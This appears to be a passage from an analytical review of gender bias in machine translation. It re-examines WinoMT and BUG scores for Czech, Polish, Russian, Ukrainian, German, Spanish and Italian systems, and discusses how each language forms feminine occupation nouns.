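| ΔS | 30.5 | 26.3 | 10.2 |

A single network produced all three sets of translations, so differences between models cannot explain the gap between Czech and Russian, though the amount of training text or the scoring could. The similarity between Czech and German may be specific to WinoMT. On BUG, a test set of naturally occurring sentences, Limisiewicz and colleagues measured a ΔG of 32.5 in German and 9.2 in Czech.

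### Translation quality and bias

Kocmi and colleagues also compared the bias scores with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. They pooled the systems for all four languages to calculate the correlations.

| | ΔG | ΔS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender accuracy | −0.85 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| ΔG | | −0.38 | −0.72 |
| ΔS | | | 0.21 |

Systems with higher BLEU scores had higher gender accuracy and a smaller ΔG, but not a smaller ΔS. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that better systems make fewer errors overall but rely more on stereotypes. The evidence for increased reliance is weak, because a correlation of 0.21 across 47 results is hard to distinguish from zero. However, Lee and colleagues later found a much stronger correlation among multilingual models. BLEU scores are also not comparable between languages, so pooling them mixes differences between systems with differences between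 languages.

A single correlation can also miss a nonlinear relationship. In Czech, ΔS was 16.3 for the least accurate system, rose to 34.5 for eTranslation, which was 70.9% accurate, and fell to 22.7 for the most accurate system. A very accurate system makes too few errors to have a large ΔS, while a weak one may write too few feminine nouns. In Polish, for example, zlabs-nlp had the smallest ΔS in the test, 4.3, but the largest ΔG, 50.3, so it came close to always using the masculine.

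### Unread nouns and neutral sentences

The procedure found no gender for some nouns, which lowers the Russian scores, as it probably did in 2019. The table gives Kocmi and colleagues' figures for the share of these nouns in the 2020 test, averaged over the systems.

| Unread nouns | Czech | German | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sentences about men | 1.33% | 1.61% | 1.37% | 12.89% |
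| In sentences about women | 1.30% | 1.38% | 1.84% | 13.53% |

Kocmi and colleagues considered leaving these sentences out instead of counting them as errors, but each system would then have had a different test set. In Czech, many unread nouns came from bad translations, such as "hairdresser" translated as a hair salon, and those should count as errors. Russian systems are unlikely to make such mistakes ten times as often as Czech ones, so the analyser probably caused most of the Russian cases. Kocmi and colleagues expected a word list to help in Russian too.

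If 13% of the Russian nouns were unread, OPPO's accuracy on the rest was about 43.2 / 0.87, or close to 50%. The same correction raises its Polish score only from 68.2% to 69.3%. This narrows the gap between the two languages from 25 points to just under 20, so unread nouns would explain about a fifth of the original gap.

However, the true rate in Russian was probably about twice as high. Kocmi and colleagues mention that Czech systems had 90 unread nouns on average, which is 2.63% of the 3,418 sentences and exactly the sum of the two Czech percentages in the table. The table's percentages therefore appear to be shares of the whole test set, so the men's and women's figures should be added. The total would then be about 3% in German and Polish and about 26% in Russian.

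The Russian scores also fit an unread rate of 26% better than one of 13%. At the 13% rate, a translator that always writes the masculine would score about 41%, but four of the eight Russian systems scored below that. At the 26% rate, it would score about 34%, and none of the eight scored lower.

The neutral sentences lower the German and Russian scores too. They make up 6% of the full test set, and a translation that uses a masculine or feminine noun for one of them counts as wrong. The table shows OPPO's accuracy corrected for both problems, assuming that OPPO got no neutral sentence right and had an average share of unread nouns.

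| OPPO's gender accuracy | Czech | German | Polish | Russian | Gap between Polish and Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 79% | 76% | 68% | 43% | 25 points |
| Without neutral sentences | 79% | 81% | 68% | 46% | 22 points |
| Also without unread nouns, at the lower rate | 80% | 82% | 69% | 53% | 16 points |
| Also without unread nouns, at the higher rate | 81% | 84% | 70% | 64% | 6 points |

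The bottom row probably overcorrects the Russian score, because OPPO was a better system than most and may have had fewer unread nouns. Even so, differences in measurement could account for more than half of the gap between Polish and Russian. OPPO also scored slightly higher in Czech than in German, but this difference disappears when the neutral sentences are removed. Comparing languages on WinoMT requires the same sentences and similar rates of unread nouns, and the published scores meet neither condition.

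### Human checks of the automatic labels

Stanovsky and colleagues (2019) and Kocmi and colleagues (2020) both checked their automatic gender labels by asking native speakers to label the gender of people in a sample of translations. In 2019, agreement was above 85% for every language and system, and averaged 87%. The speakers agreed with each other only 90% of the time, partly because some translations were incoherent. In 2020, two annotators labeled 300 sentences per language, and a third resolved disagreements. The automatic labels were correct for 96.3% of the Czech sentences and 98.8% of the Polish ones.

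The word lists account for most of this accuracy. The analyser was right for only 64.3% of the 284 Czech translations that the list could not settle, and for 78.7% of a sample of 300 such Polish translations. These are the hardest cases, but they suggest how much less reliable the labels could be in a language without a list. Kocmi and colleagues did not repeat the human check for German or Russian.

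Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) later checked both in *GFST*. They trained their own systems and asked fluent speakers to judge 100 WinoMT translations in each of three languages, with no neutral sentences. The table compares the speakers' judgements with the automatic accuracy on the full test set. The "retrained" systems had extra training text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine sentences.

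| System | Automatic accuracy | Accuracy according to speakers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 79% |
| German, retrained | 85.4% | 93% |
| Italian | 38.8% | 50% |
| Italian, retrained | 50.0% | 65% |
| Russian | 34.1% | 80% |
| Russian, retrained | 39.0% | 79% |

The Russian system scores far below the German one in the automatic evaluation but about the same in the human evaluation. Retraining raised its automatic score by five points, but the only Russian annotator saw no improvement. Although the check was small, with a sampling error of about eight points either way, the 46-point difference is much too large to be due to chance.

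Unread nouns probably explain much of it, especially at the higher rate. The speakers also accepted translations valid for either gender, which made up as much as 11% of some samples. An Italian example is *la guardia* (the guard), which is grammatically feminine but can refer to a man. The automatic procedure marked it wrong because the English had *he*.

The speakers marked a translation as wrong if some words referred to the person as a man and others as a woman, which happened in up to 19% of the sentences in a sample. In *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, Choubey and colleagues report that all of these translations had the wrong gender on the noun but the right one on a pronoun. The systems had therefore often used the gender information in one part of the sentence but not in another.

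### Separate estimates for women and men

Neutral sentences affect ΔG, so OPPO's ΔG of −1.9 in German is not reliable evidence that it translated women slightly better than men. If a system translates neutral sentences with masculine nouns, its masculine precision falls, which lowers its masculine F1 and therefore ΔG. A stronger masculine default on these sentences can thus make a system look less biased.

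Choubey and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only the recall for men and women, which the neutral sentences do not affect. Their first German system had a ΔG of only 0.4, but its recall was 18.8 points higher for men. In French, ΔG was −0.2 and the difference in recall was 13.3 points. A ΔG near zero in German or French is therefore not evidence of equal treatment when neutral sentences are included. This distortion does not arise in Czech and Polish because they had no neutral sentences.

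Recall for the 2020 systems can be estimated from accuracy and ΔG. The OPPO figures below assume that it used masculine nouns in every neutral sentence and that unread nouns were equally common for men and women.

| Target language | Men translated correctly | Women translated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| German | about 88% | about 73% |
| Czech | about 90% | about 67% |
| Polish | about 90% | about 46% |
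| Russian | about 72% | about 20% |

The German estimate is the least certain because it depends most on the neutral sentences. Accuracy for men is nearly the same in German, Czech and Polish, so these languages differ almost entirely in accuracy for women. In Russian, the analyser failed to read some nouns, which lowers accuracy for both women and men. Without those nouns, OPPO's accuracy for women would still be only about a quarter, so the analyser's failures explain much of the low overall score but not the imbalance between women and men.

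Systems may fail to produce feminine nouns because they do not connect the pronoun to the right person. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations* describes an experiment that removes this difficulty. The researchers trained systems to read gender tags attached to English words, then tagged each WinoMT occupation with the correct gender.

| Target language | Accuracy without tags | Accuracy with tags | Masculine nouns per feminine noun, without tags | Masculine nouns per feminine noun, with tags |
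|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.7% | 89.0% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| French | 48.6% | 81.5% | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Russian | 32.3% | 55.9% | 8.4 | 2.5 |

With the tags, the German system came close to the maximum of about 94%, assuming that neutral sentences count as errors. The Russian system improved by a similar number of points but still produced 2.5 masculine nouns for every feminine one. Unread nouns lower accuracy, but they have little effect on this ratio if they are about equally common for both genders. Difficulty interpreting the pronoun cannot explain the imbalance, because the tags already gave the correct gender. The remaining imbalance could come from Russian occupations that lack a common feminine noun, or from feminine nouns that were too rare in the training text for the system to learn.

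## Words for women's occupations in Slavic, Romance and Germanic languages

A system that has correctly linked *she* to an occupation still needs a word for a woman who does that job. In the experiment with gender tags, the Russian translations still had 2.5 masculine nouns for every feminine one. Some of those masculine nouns may be what a Russian speaker would have written. How many depends on which feminine nouns people use, and this varies a good deal among the Slavic languages.

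### Four ways to refer to a woman

| What shows that the person is a woman | Examples |
|---|---|
| The noun's ending | Spanish *abogada* (lawyer), French *mécanicienne* (mechanic), German *Lehrerin* (teacher), Czech *lékařka* (doctor), Ukrainian *лікарка* (doctor) |
| The article alone | Spanish *la periodista*, French *la journaliste*, Italian *la giornalista* (all "journalist") |
| A word for "Mrs" before a masculine noun | Polish *pani weterynarz* (vet) |
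| A feminine verb after a masculine noun | Russian *врач пришла* ("the doctor came") |

Most of the languages mark women's occupations in more than one way. Russian has ordinary feminine nouns such as *учительница* (teacher), and German has a few nouns, such as *Angestellte* (employee), where the article *der* or *die* shows whether the person is a man or a woman.

German comes closest to having a single rule, because *-in* can follow almost any masculine occupation noun. Starko and Synchak, in *Feminine Personal Nouns in Ukrainian* (2023), contrast this "standard formula" with Ukrainian, where speakers must choose among several suffixes. The Romance languages also have competing forms, such as *la juez* and *la jueza* for a female judge in Spanish, and *auteure* and *autrice* for a female author in French. Some Italian women lawyers call themselves *avvocato*, the masculine form, which is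 similar to the Russian pattern.

In Polish, the masculine noun after *pani* does not change with grammatical case. "To the mechanic" is *do pani mechanik* for a woman and *do mechanika* for a man, so the missing ending is a sign that the person is a woman. Russian has no such sign, because *врач* ("doctor") takes the same case endings for men and women. An adjective before it normally stays masculine, though some people say *новая врач* ("the new doctor", with a feminine adjective) in conversation. The verb shows gender only in the past tense and only if the doctor is its subject, so nothing in *Медсестра помогла врачу* ("The nurse helped the doctor") shows whether the doctor is a man or a woman.

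### Which feminine nouns speakers accept

According to Starko and Synchak, standard Russian generally rejects feminine occupation nouns and leaves them to colloquial speech, while West Slavic languages such as Czech and Polish form them much more widely and regularly. This is a broad generalisation from a paper about Ukrainian, and *учительница* is one of many exceptions. But *Feminitives in linguistic-cultural consciousness of Russian native and non-native speakers* (2025) similarly reports that most occupations in Russian have no feminine noun or only a stylistically marked one. As a result, the rules for agreement with these nouns are not fully settled, and even native speakers have difficulty with them.

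In *Gender, Language and Perception*, Komova (2024) surveyed Russian speakers about occupation nouns and stereotypes, and writes that a significant part of the population still resists inclusive language.

Czech has a feminine noun for nearly every occupation in WinoMT. Kocmi and colleagues report only two exceptions, "guest" and "mover", which they removed from the Czech test. Polish can also form a feminine from most masculine nouns by changing the suffix, but some of the resulting occupation nouns are rare and missing from the major dictionaries. Institutions have begun to give advice on this, including Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, whose guide *Rekomendacje językowe UAM* (Kiełkiewicz-Janowiak, Błaszkowska and Dopierała-Kalińska, 2024) lists nouns for people at the university and advises on wording that leaves gender out.

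### The change in Ukrainian

Ukrainian has changed the most. *Feminized Job Titles in the 20th‑21st Centuries* (Makarets’, 2023) describes how dictionaries recorded a growing number of feminine job titles throughout the 20th century and into the 21st. In newspapers, the main increase came later. Starko and Synchak searched Ukrainian press texts from 2000 to 2022 for 744 feminine occupation nouns. The nouns' frequency per million words was fairly stable until 2015, then rose by 15–24% a year, except in 2020 and 2022. Five such increases would make the nouns two to three times as frequent. Nouns for female athletes, which were already well established, showed no clear trend over the same period.

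More women also entered politics and the army in those years, so part of the increase could come from newspapers writing about them more often. The clearest evidence of a change in wording therefore concerns a single person, Dalia Grybauskaitė, who was president of Lithuania from 2009 to 2019.

| Years | Masculine *президент* | Feminine *президентка* |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2015 | 804 | 3 |
| 2021–2022 | 21 | 86 |

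The feminine share rose from under 1% to 80%. Starko and Synchak also found a greater number of distinct feminine nouns in the later years, with 535 of the 744 in 2022. This is weaker evidence because their collection for 2022 has 255 million words and punctuation marks, compared with 2.3 million for 2000, and rare words are more likely to appear in a larger collection. They link the change to the revolution of 2014, the war with Russia and the growing public role of women.

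Official norms changed in the same period. The 2019 spelling rules list four feminine suffixes. The national classification of occupations still gives most titles in the masculine, but since August 2020 employers may use a feminine version in a woman's personnel records. Kravtsov (2020), in *Фемінітиви та інші зміни у Класифікаторі професій*, warned that women could lose money or time off as a result. Regulations that grant shorter hours or early retirement for hazardous jobs list only the old titles, so an official might refuse these benefits to a woman with a feminine title.

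In October 2021, Ukraine's language standards commission published a long list of medical titles, with rules for choosing the suffix, in *Рекомендації щодо творення та вживання назв професій у медичній сфері*. The commission recommends *лікарка* for a female doctor and *хірургиня* for a female surgeon. Its chair, Yuliia Chernobrov, has since told Ukrinform that the Institute of the Ukrainian Language did not support this approach and that a universal list is impossible (*National Language Commission*). Chernobrov also recommends other means, including *пані* ("Mrs") before a noun, as in Polish. The Interior Ministry recommends feminine titles in its guidance, *Методичні рекомендації щодо використання гендерно чутливої мови в органах системи МВС* (2026), and tells staff not to use them in a joking, ironic or contemptuous tone.

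Many feminine nouns in *-ичка* sound colloquial or mocking, and some refer to a different job than the masculine noun does. In the newspaper texts, *історичка* always meant a history teacher, while a female historian was called *історикиня*. A translation that used *історичка* for "historian" would therefore be wrong even though its gender was correct.

M2M-100 came out in 2020, so its training text predates the last part of this change. Professional translators noticed the change too. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues hired translators to produce masculine and feminine versions of 100 WinoMT sentences, some asked about formal language and recent language policy. The researchers told them to write what sounded natural to them rather than what the rules prescribed.

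### Sixteen Polish occupations

Kocmi and colleagues looked up the WinoMT occupations in the online *Grammatical Dictionary of Polish* and found 16 words with no feminine noun derived from the masculine:

- appraiser, driver, electrician, engineer, firefighter, guest, investigator, mechanic
- pathologist, plumber, scientist, sheriff, surgeon, taxpayer, veterinarian, witness

These words stayed in the test, and *pani* with a masculine noun counted as feminine. Even so, the systems conveyed the feminine in only 1.5% of the translations. In one of these successes, a system wrote *pani weterynarz* although the English had no equivalent of *pani*.

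Polish speakers can use *pani* ("Mrs") with nearly any occupation, so the low figure is not due to a gap in the language. But the English phrase "the mechanic" contains no such title, so a translation system has to add a word to convey the gender indicated by a pronoun elsewhere in the sentence. One system correctly translated "walked away from her" as *od niej odeszła*, with a feminine pronoun, but translated "the mechanic", the person "her" refers to, as *mechanika*, the form for a man.

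The scoring may have counted a few good translations as errors. In *Inżynier powiedziała* ("The engineer said"), the noun is masculine, but the feminine verb shows that the engineer is a woman. The procedure would probably have marked this as an error because the word list contains *inżynier* as a masculine noun.

These 16 words explain only part of the difference between Polish and Czech. Just three of them (driver, mechanic and sheriff) are among the 40 occupations in WinoBias, which supplies most of the sentences. The 16 words therefore probably account for about a tenth of the sentences about women. OPPO translated an estimated 46% of women correctly in Polish and 67% in Czech. If it managed only 1.5% on a tenth of the Polish sentences, it must have reached about 51% on the rest:

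(46 − 0.1 × 1.5) / 0.9 ≈ 51

Leaving out the 16 words would reduce the gap from 21 points to about 16. Most of OPPO's errors on Polish women must have involved occupations that have a feminine noun in the dictionary.

### Russian nouns that are masculine by default

Staliūnaitė and colleagues used Komova's classification to mark the occupations in WinoMT for which Russian speakers use a masculine noun for both genders. They tested whether translations varied less when the English sentence named one of these occupations. For each sentence, they sampled 128 translations and calculated an entropy score, which is higher when the translations differ more in meaning. They divided this score by the average score for the versions of the sentence with *he*, *she* and *they*. The table gives the estimated effect of a default-masculine noun on this ratio. The "debiased" Opus-MT is a version in which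 the researchers removed gender associations from occupation words in the encoder.

| Model | Noun is the subject | Noun is the object |
|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | −0.40 | 0.04 |
| Opus-MT, debiased | −0.26 | 0.00 |
| M2M-100 | −0.20 | −0.22 |

A negative coefficient means less variation. Staliūnaitė and colleagues conclude that translations vary less in gender when a noun is masculine by default. One would expect this if the systems had learned normal Russian usage, but the evidence is weaker than the coefficients suggest.

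The entropy score compares whole sentences, so it also reflects differences unrelated to gender. When the researchers counted only the gender of the noun, all six coefficients were between −0.05 and 0.00. That measure can't fall much in Russian, because the nouns are nearly always masculine.

The division is a more serious problem. The three ratios for a sentence always average exactly 1, whatever the scores are:

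(H_he + H_she + H_they) / 3 ÷ average of the three = 1

The occupation is the same in all three versions, so it cannot raise or lower this average. An effect of −0.40 must come from something else, perhaps incomplete groups of sentences, the versions with personal names that the researchers added, or other variables in the analysis. Scores without the division would avoid the problem, but the appendix prints identical rows for two different entropy measures of Opus-MT's Russian translations, so at least one row is probably wrong. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is not reliable.

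The researchers sampled Opus-MT's translations of *The mechanic called to inform someone that she had completed the repair* into four languages. 43 of the 128 Spanish samples had a feminine noun, as did some of the French ones. None of the Russian samples contained any feminine form, and the entropy score was zero, so the verb was evidently masculine as well. A Russian reader would assume that the mechanic was a man. By contrast, the samples about a female courier that had a feminine verb were good Russian.

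The Ukrainian result for the mechanic shows the opposite problem. The researchers counted 72 of 128 samples as feminine and quote the form *механіка*. In standard Ukrainian, this is either the word for mechanics, the branch of physics, or a case form of the masculine *механік*. Under the commission's rules, a female mechanic would be *механікиня*. A test that checks only grammatical gender could count *механіка* as a correct translation.

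### What a fair score would accept

Counting *врач пришла* as an error lowers Russian scores for women but not for men, so it exaggerates the gender gap. This, along with nouns that the automatic procedure failed to analyze, may explain why Choubey and colleagues' Russian annotator accepted far more translations than the procedure did.

Accepting every masculine noun would be just as misleading, because a system that always writes the masculine would then get a perfect score. Scoring therefore has to depend on the gender of the verb. Russian speakers sometimes use masculine forms throughout a sentence about a woman, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues note, so *врач пришёл* is not always a grammatical mistake. It is still a translation error if the English has *she*, because it drops the information that the doctor is a woman and leads most readers to think of a man.

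The following forms would be reasonable to accept for a woman, provided that no other word refers to her as a man.

| Target language | Acceptable forms |
|---|---|
| Spanish, French, Italian | A feminine noun, or a noun with one form for both genders and a feminine article or adjective |
| German | A noun in *-in*, or a noun like *Angestellte* after *die* |
| Czech | A feminine noun, or a noun like *vedoucí* (supervisor) with a feminine verb or adjective |
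| Polish | A feminine noun, even if dictionaries omit it; *pani* and a masculine noun; a masculine noun with a feminine verb |
| Ukrainian | Any neutral feminine noun; *пані* and a masculine noun; a masculine noun with a feminine verb |
| Russian | A neutral feminine noun, or a masculine noun with a feminine verb or pronoun |

By this standard, the 2020 test was too lenient with Czech nouns like *vedoucí*, because it accepted them even when a masculine verb such as *řekl* ("said") followed. In Polish and Russian it was too strict, because it ignored the verb when the noun was masculine.

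Some translations don't show the person's gender, like the Russian sentence about the nurse who helped the doctor, or a French one with *l'architecte* and no adjective. These need their own category, because counting them as correct would reward systems for avoiding feminine forms, and counting them as wrong would penalise ordinary Russian and French. Researchers could report how often a system leaves gender unmarked for women and for men. They could also report how often it uses a feminine noun where a neutral one exists, which would distinguish a Russian system that writes *врач* for a female doctor from one that writes *учитель* for a female teacher.

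## Opus-MT, mBART-50 and M2M-100 on natural sentences

The WinoMT sentences are short, averaging about 14 words, and follow a few fixed templates. A translation system may have seen little text like them in training, so its errors on them could differ from its errors on ordinary writing. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, therefore collected 108,419 sentences from Wikipedia, medical abstracts and Covid-19 research papers. They named the collection BUG and used it to test three free systems: Opus-MT, the smallest M2M-100, and mBART-50, another Facebook AI model, which covers about 50 languages. The target languages were Czech, Russian, Ukrainian, German, Spanish, Italian, Arabic and Hebrew.

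### Finding the sentences

Levy and colleagues built BUG in four steps:

1. They wrote 14 grammatical patterns, based on the sentences in WinoMT. Each pattern links an occupation noun to a pronoun. One of them matches a noun with a relative clause that contains *himself* or *herself*, as in "an officer who distinguished himself".
2. A search engine for grammatical structures, SPIKE, retrieved the matching sentences.
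3. They kept sentences with any of 183 occupations from a US census list. This removed nouns that don't refer to people, and nouns like "princess" that already show gender in English.
4. They took each person's gender from the pronoun and used US workforce figures to label the sentence stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral.

The sentences average 31 words, twice the length of those in WinoMT, and more than a third contain several pronouns. But the labels are less reliable. Human annotators checked about 1,700 sentences and agreed with the gender label in 85% of them. In two thirds of the 30 errors that Levy and colleagues analysed, the pattern had linked the pronoun to the wrong person. In "A physician who respects her autonomy", for example, *her* refers to a patient, and the physician's gender is unknown.

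Errors like this exaggerate the gender gap. A masculine translation of "physician" counts as correct if the wrongly linked pronoun is *his*, but as an error if it is *her*.

### Results by language

Each cell gives the scores of Opus-MT, mBART-50 and the 418-million-parameter M2M-100, in that order. The last two rows are simple averages.

| Target language | Gender accuracy (%) | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
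| Czech | 83.2 / 85.0 / 76.1 | 26.3 / 20.7 / 48.6 | 23.6 / 21.7 / 20.4 |
| Russian | 68.7 / 73.5 / 68.6 | 47.1 / 33.4 / 55.2 | 17.3 / 12.6 / 13.9 |
| Ukrainian | 67.1 / 71.5 / 67.8 | 35.4 / 26.1 / 48.4 | 17.3 / 16.2 / 15.8 |
| German | 75.7 / 77.2 / 70.0 | 24.9 / 25.0 / 44.1 | 15.2 / 17.2 / 16.8 |
| Spanish | 63.4 / 62.8 / 57.1 | 20.5 / 20.1 / 43.9 | 15.5 / 15.8 / 15.5 |
| Italian | 58.8 / 61.1 / 55.8 | 32.8 / 27.2 / 48.6 | 19.8 / 20.9 / 20.8 |
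| Slavic average | 73.0 / 76.7 / 70.8 | 36.3 / 26.7 / 50.7 | 19.4 / 16.8 / 16.7 |
| Western European average | 66.0 / 67.0 / 61.0 | 26.1 / 24.1 / 45.5 | 16.8 / 18.0 / 17.7 |

These scores are historical, since the three models were among the best free translation systems in 2021 but no longer are. The dataset has also changed slightly, and its online repository, *A Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, now lists 105,687 sentences after corrections.

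All three systems had their highest accuracy in Czech and their largest ΔG in Russian. On average, ΔG was larger in the Slavic languages, by 10 points for Opus-MT, five for M2M-100 and less than three for mBART-50. The systems translated into the same languages, so grammar alone cannot explain why this difference was so much larger for Opus-MT than for mBART-50.

ΔG also varied widely within the Slavic group. Opus-MT's ΔG was 21 points higher in Russian than in Czech, about twice the difference between the Slavic and Western European averages. Its ΔG in Czech was close to its ΔG in German.

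### The effect of having more men in the test set

All three systems were more accurate in the Slavic languages. For Opus-MT, the averages were 73% and 66%. This is surprising because ΔG was also larger in the Slavic languages, and it reverses the 2019 WinoMT results, where Russian and Ukrainian were at or near the bottom.

One reason is that 82,270 of the 108,419 sentences, or 76%, are about men. The imaginary translator that always writes the masculine would score 76% on BUG and 47% on WinoMT. Opus-MT beats that BUG score only in Czech. In Russian, Opus-MT and M2M-100 have almost the same accuracy (68.7% and 68.6%), although M2M-100's ΔG is eight points higher. M2M-100's extra errors on women hardly affect its accuracy because so few of the test sentences are about women.

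The share of men also affects ΔG, which compares F1 scores. Suppose a system translates 90% of men and 90% of women correctly, and gives everyone else the opposite gender. Its feminine translations then include many men, simply because there are more men to get wrong:

feminine precision = (0.9 × 26,149) / (0.9 × 26,149 + 0.1 × 82,270) ≈ 74%

masculine precision = (0.9 × 82,270) / (0.9 × 82,270 + 0.1 × 26,149) ≈ 97%

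The resulting F1 scores are about 81 and 93, so ΔG is 12 even though the system is equally accurate for men and women. If it is right for 80% of each, ΔG is 20. Levy and colleagues argue that ΔG and ΔS are relative measures and that their values are similar to those in earlier work. But a system that is equally accurate for men and women can have a ΔG of 20 on BUG and about zero on a balanced set.

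A better comparison would use separate accuracy figures for men and women. The paper does not report them, but we can estimate them from accuracy and ΔG if we assume what share of nouns the software failed to read. That share is probably high in Spanish. If the software had read every noun, Opus-MT's Spanish scores would mean that it translated 77% of women correctly but only 59% of men, and translated the other 41% of men as women. This is hard to believe of a model that strongly defaulted to the masculine in other tests.

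In *The power of Prompts*, Sant, Escolano and colleagues (2024) later tested the 1.2-billion-parameter M2M-100 in Spanish on Gold BUG, the human-checked part of the dataset. The model's accuracy and F1 scores imply that many nouns, about a quarter, were again read as neither masculine nor feminine. Some of these were probably nouns like *estudiante* (student), which have one form for both genders, and others probably resulted from errors in matching words across long sentences.

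The next table gives estimates for Opus-MT. They assume that Italian has the same 25% rate as Spanish, because the same kind of software read both languages in 2019. The rates for the other languages are based on the 2020 WinoMT test. The estimates also assume that, in each language, unread nouns are equally common for men and women.

| Target language | Assumed unread nouns | Men translated correctly | Women translated correctly | Average of the two |
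|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 3% | 93% | 52% | 73% |
| Russian | 13% | 83% | 23% | 53% |
| Ukrainian | 13% | 76% | 38% | 57% |
| German | 3% | 79% | 65% | 72% |
| Spanish | 25% | 68% | 48% | 58% |
| Italian | 25% | 67% | 33% | 50% |

(The higher Russian rate of 26% that fits the 2020 scores is not possible here. With so many unread nouns, Opus-MT could not have had both an accuracy of 68.7% and a ΔG of 47.)

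The last column estimates accuracy with equal numbers of men and women. The Slavic languages average 61% and the Western European ones 60%, so almost all of the seven-point difference disappears. It would also disappear if there were no unread nouns, with averages of 64% and 66%. Opus-MT was better on men in the Slavic languages and on women in the Western European ones, and BUG gives men three times as much weight as women.

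Unread nouns also contributed to the original difference, because they lower scores mainly in Spanish and Italian. Excluding them from the estimates as well leaves the Western European languages ahead by about six points, 73% to 67%. The individual figures are rough, especially for Italian and Ukrainian, for which nobody has measured the rate of unread nouns on BUG.

### Czech on a balanced set

A test with equal numbers of men and women supports this explanation. In *Gender-specific Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sánchez, Andrews and colleagues (2023) drew four equal groups from Gold BUG: men and women, each in stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles. They tested Meta's multilingual model NLLB (about 3 billion parameters) and the general language model Llama 2 (70 billion). The table gives gender accuracy, and the last column is NLLB's accuracy on men minus its accuracy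 on women.

| Target language | NLLB | Llama 2 | NLLB, men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 59.3% | 57.2% | 6.5 |
| Russian | 36.6% | 39.5% | 25.0 |
| Ukrainian | 41.2% | 42.1% | 11.1 |
| German | 66.4% | 67.8% | 11.8 |
| Spanish | 52.5% | 50.0% | 10.1 |
| Italian | 46.2% | 45.4% | 12.5 |

NLLB averages 46% in the Slavic languages and 55% in the other three, and Llama 2's averages are almost the same. This reverses the order in the full dataset, but it doesn't directly test Opus-MT because the systems are different. The sample is also small, since Gold BUG has only 383 sentences about women, which limits the four groups to about 760 sentences in total.

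Czech still ranks above Spanish and Italian, so the share of men does not fully explain its high scores. It also did well on WinoMT, where most Czech systems in 2020 scored above 70%. Some of this advantage may come from the scoring. Levy and colleagues used the software from the earlier WinoMT tests, which Kocmi and colleagues had adapted to accept Czech nouns with one form for both genders. A similar Spanish noun could count as an error if the software failed to read its article.

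NLLB's accuracy differed least between men and women in Czech. Scoring is unlikely to explain this, because nouns that the scoring tool fails to read lower accuracy for both. The difference was about four times as large in Russian. Ukrainian was close to the Western European languages, so Russian is an exception on this measure even among the Slavic languages tested.

### Comparing the three systems

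M2M-100 had the largest ΔG in all eight target languages, usually by a wide margin. In German, its ΔG was 44, compared with 25 for each of the other two systems. The estimates below use the same method as before, with 3% of nouns unread in both languages.

| System | Czech: men correct | Czech: women correct | German: men correct | German: women correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus-MT | 93% | 52% | 79% | 65% |
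| mBART-50 | 92% | 62% | 82% | 63% |
| M2M-100 (418 million) | 92% | 26% | 82% | 34% |

The three systems are almost equally accurate on men. On women, M2M-100 is about half as accurate as Opus-MT in both languages.

The results are evidence of a stronger masculine default in the small M2M-100 rather than in multilingual models in general. mBART-50 is also multilingual, and its ΔG was lower than Opus-MT's in six of the eight languages. It was seven points higher in Arabic and 0.1 higher in German. A larger M2M-100 may do better, since Sant and colleagues measured a ΔG of 22.0 for the 1.2-billion-parameter model in Spanish, though on Gold BUG rather than the full dataset.

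Levy and colleagues suggest that mBART-50 did better because it was far larger, with 15 billion parameters against M2M-100's 418 million. The figure of 15 billion is almost certainly wrong:

- *EUROPA* (2024), which used mBART-50 to generate keywords for legal texts, lists 611 million parameters for it.
- *Advancing Multilingual Pre-training* (2022) also gives 611 million for mBART, next to 418 million for M2M-100.
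- *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) gives about 680 million for a version of mBART-50 that translates only from English.
- In *EasyNMT*, the software that Levy and colleagues used to run the models, mBART-50 takes up 2.3 gigabytes. At four bytes per parameter, a model with 15 billion would need about 60.

The mistake may come from the largest version of M2M-100, which has 15.4 billion parameters. With the correct figure, mBART-50 is about one and a half times the size of the M2M-100 model tested, rather than 36 times. Size also explains the overall results poorly, because a typical Opus-MT model has about 75 million parameters and still had a much smaller ΔG than M2M-100.

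The two multilingual models were also trained on different text. In *Multilingual Translation with Extensible Multilingual Pretraining and Finetuning*, Tang, Tran and colleagues (2020) describe training mBART-50 first to restore text in each language after words had been hidden and sentences shuffled, and then to translate, using about 230 million sentence pairs. M2M-100 was trained on 7.5 billion pairs, many of which did not include English. *Robust Domain Adaptation for Pre-trained Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (2022) points to the same contrast, describing mBART-50's data as centred on English.

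Any of these differences could have affected how often the models produce feminine forms. BUG can't separate their effects, because the models differ in all of them at once. However, the number of sentence pairs for a language doesn't predict mBART-50's results well. The model had over 10 million pairs for Russian and fewer than one million each for Ukrainian and Italian, yet its ΔG was highest in Russian.

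### Stereotypes in an unbalanced test set

ΔS was positive for every system and language, which Levy and colleagues interpret as over-reliance on stereotypes. However, a system that always chose the masculine would have a ΔS of about zero on WinoMT but a positive ΔS on BUG, because BUG's stereotypical sentences are more often about men than its anti-stereotypical ones.

The difference comes from the mix of occupations. BUG has about twice as many sentences about typically male occupations as about typically female ones. It has 54,009 stereotypical sentences and 29,877 anti-stereotypical ones. Together with the totals for men and women, these counts imply that the share of men is roughly 15 to 25 points higher among the stereotypical sentences. A translator that always uses masculine forms would therefore have a ΔS of 15 to 25, about the same as most scores in the table.

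The effect is smaller for systems that get some women right. If a system pays no attention to occupations, its ΔS is:

ΔS ≈ (accuracy on men − accuracy on women) × (share of men in stereotypical sentences − share of men in anti-stereotypical sentences)

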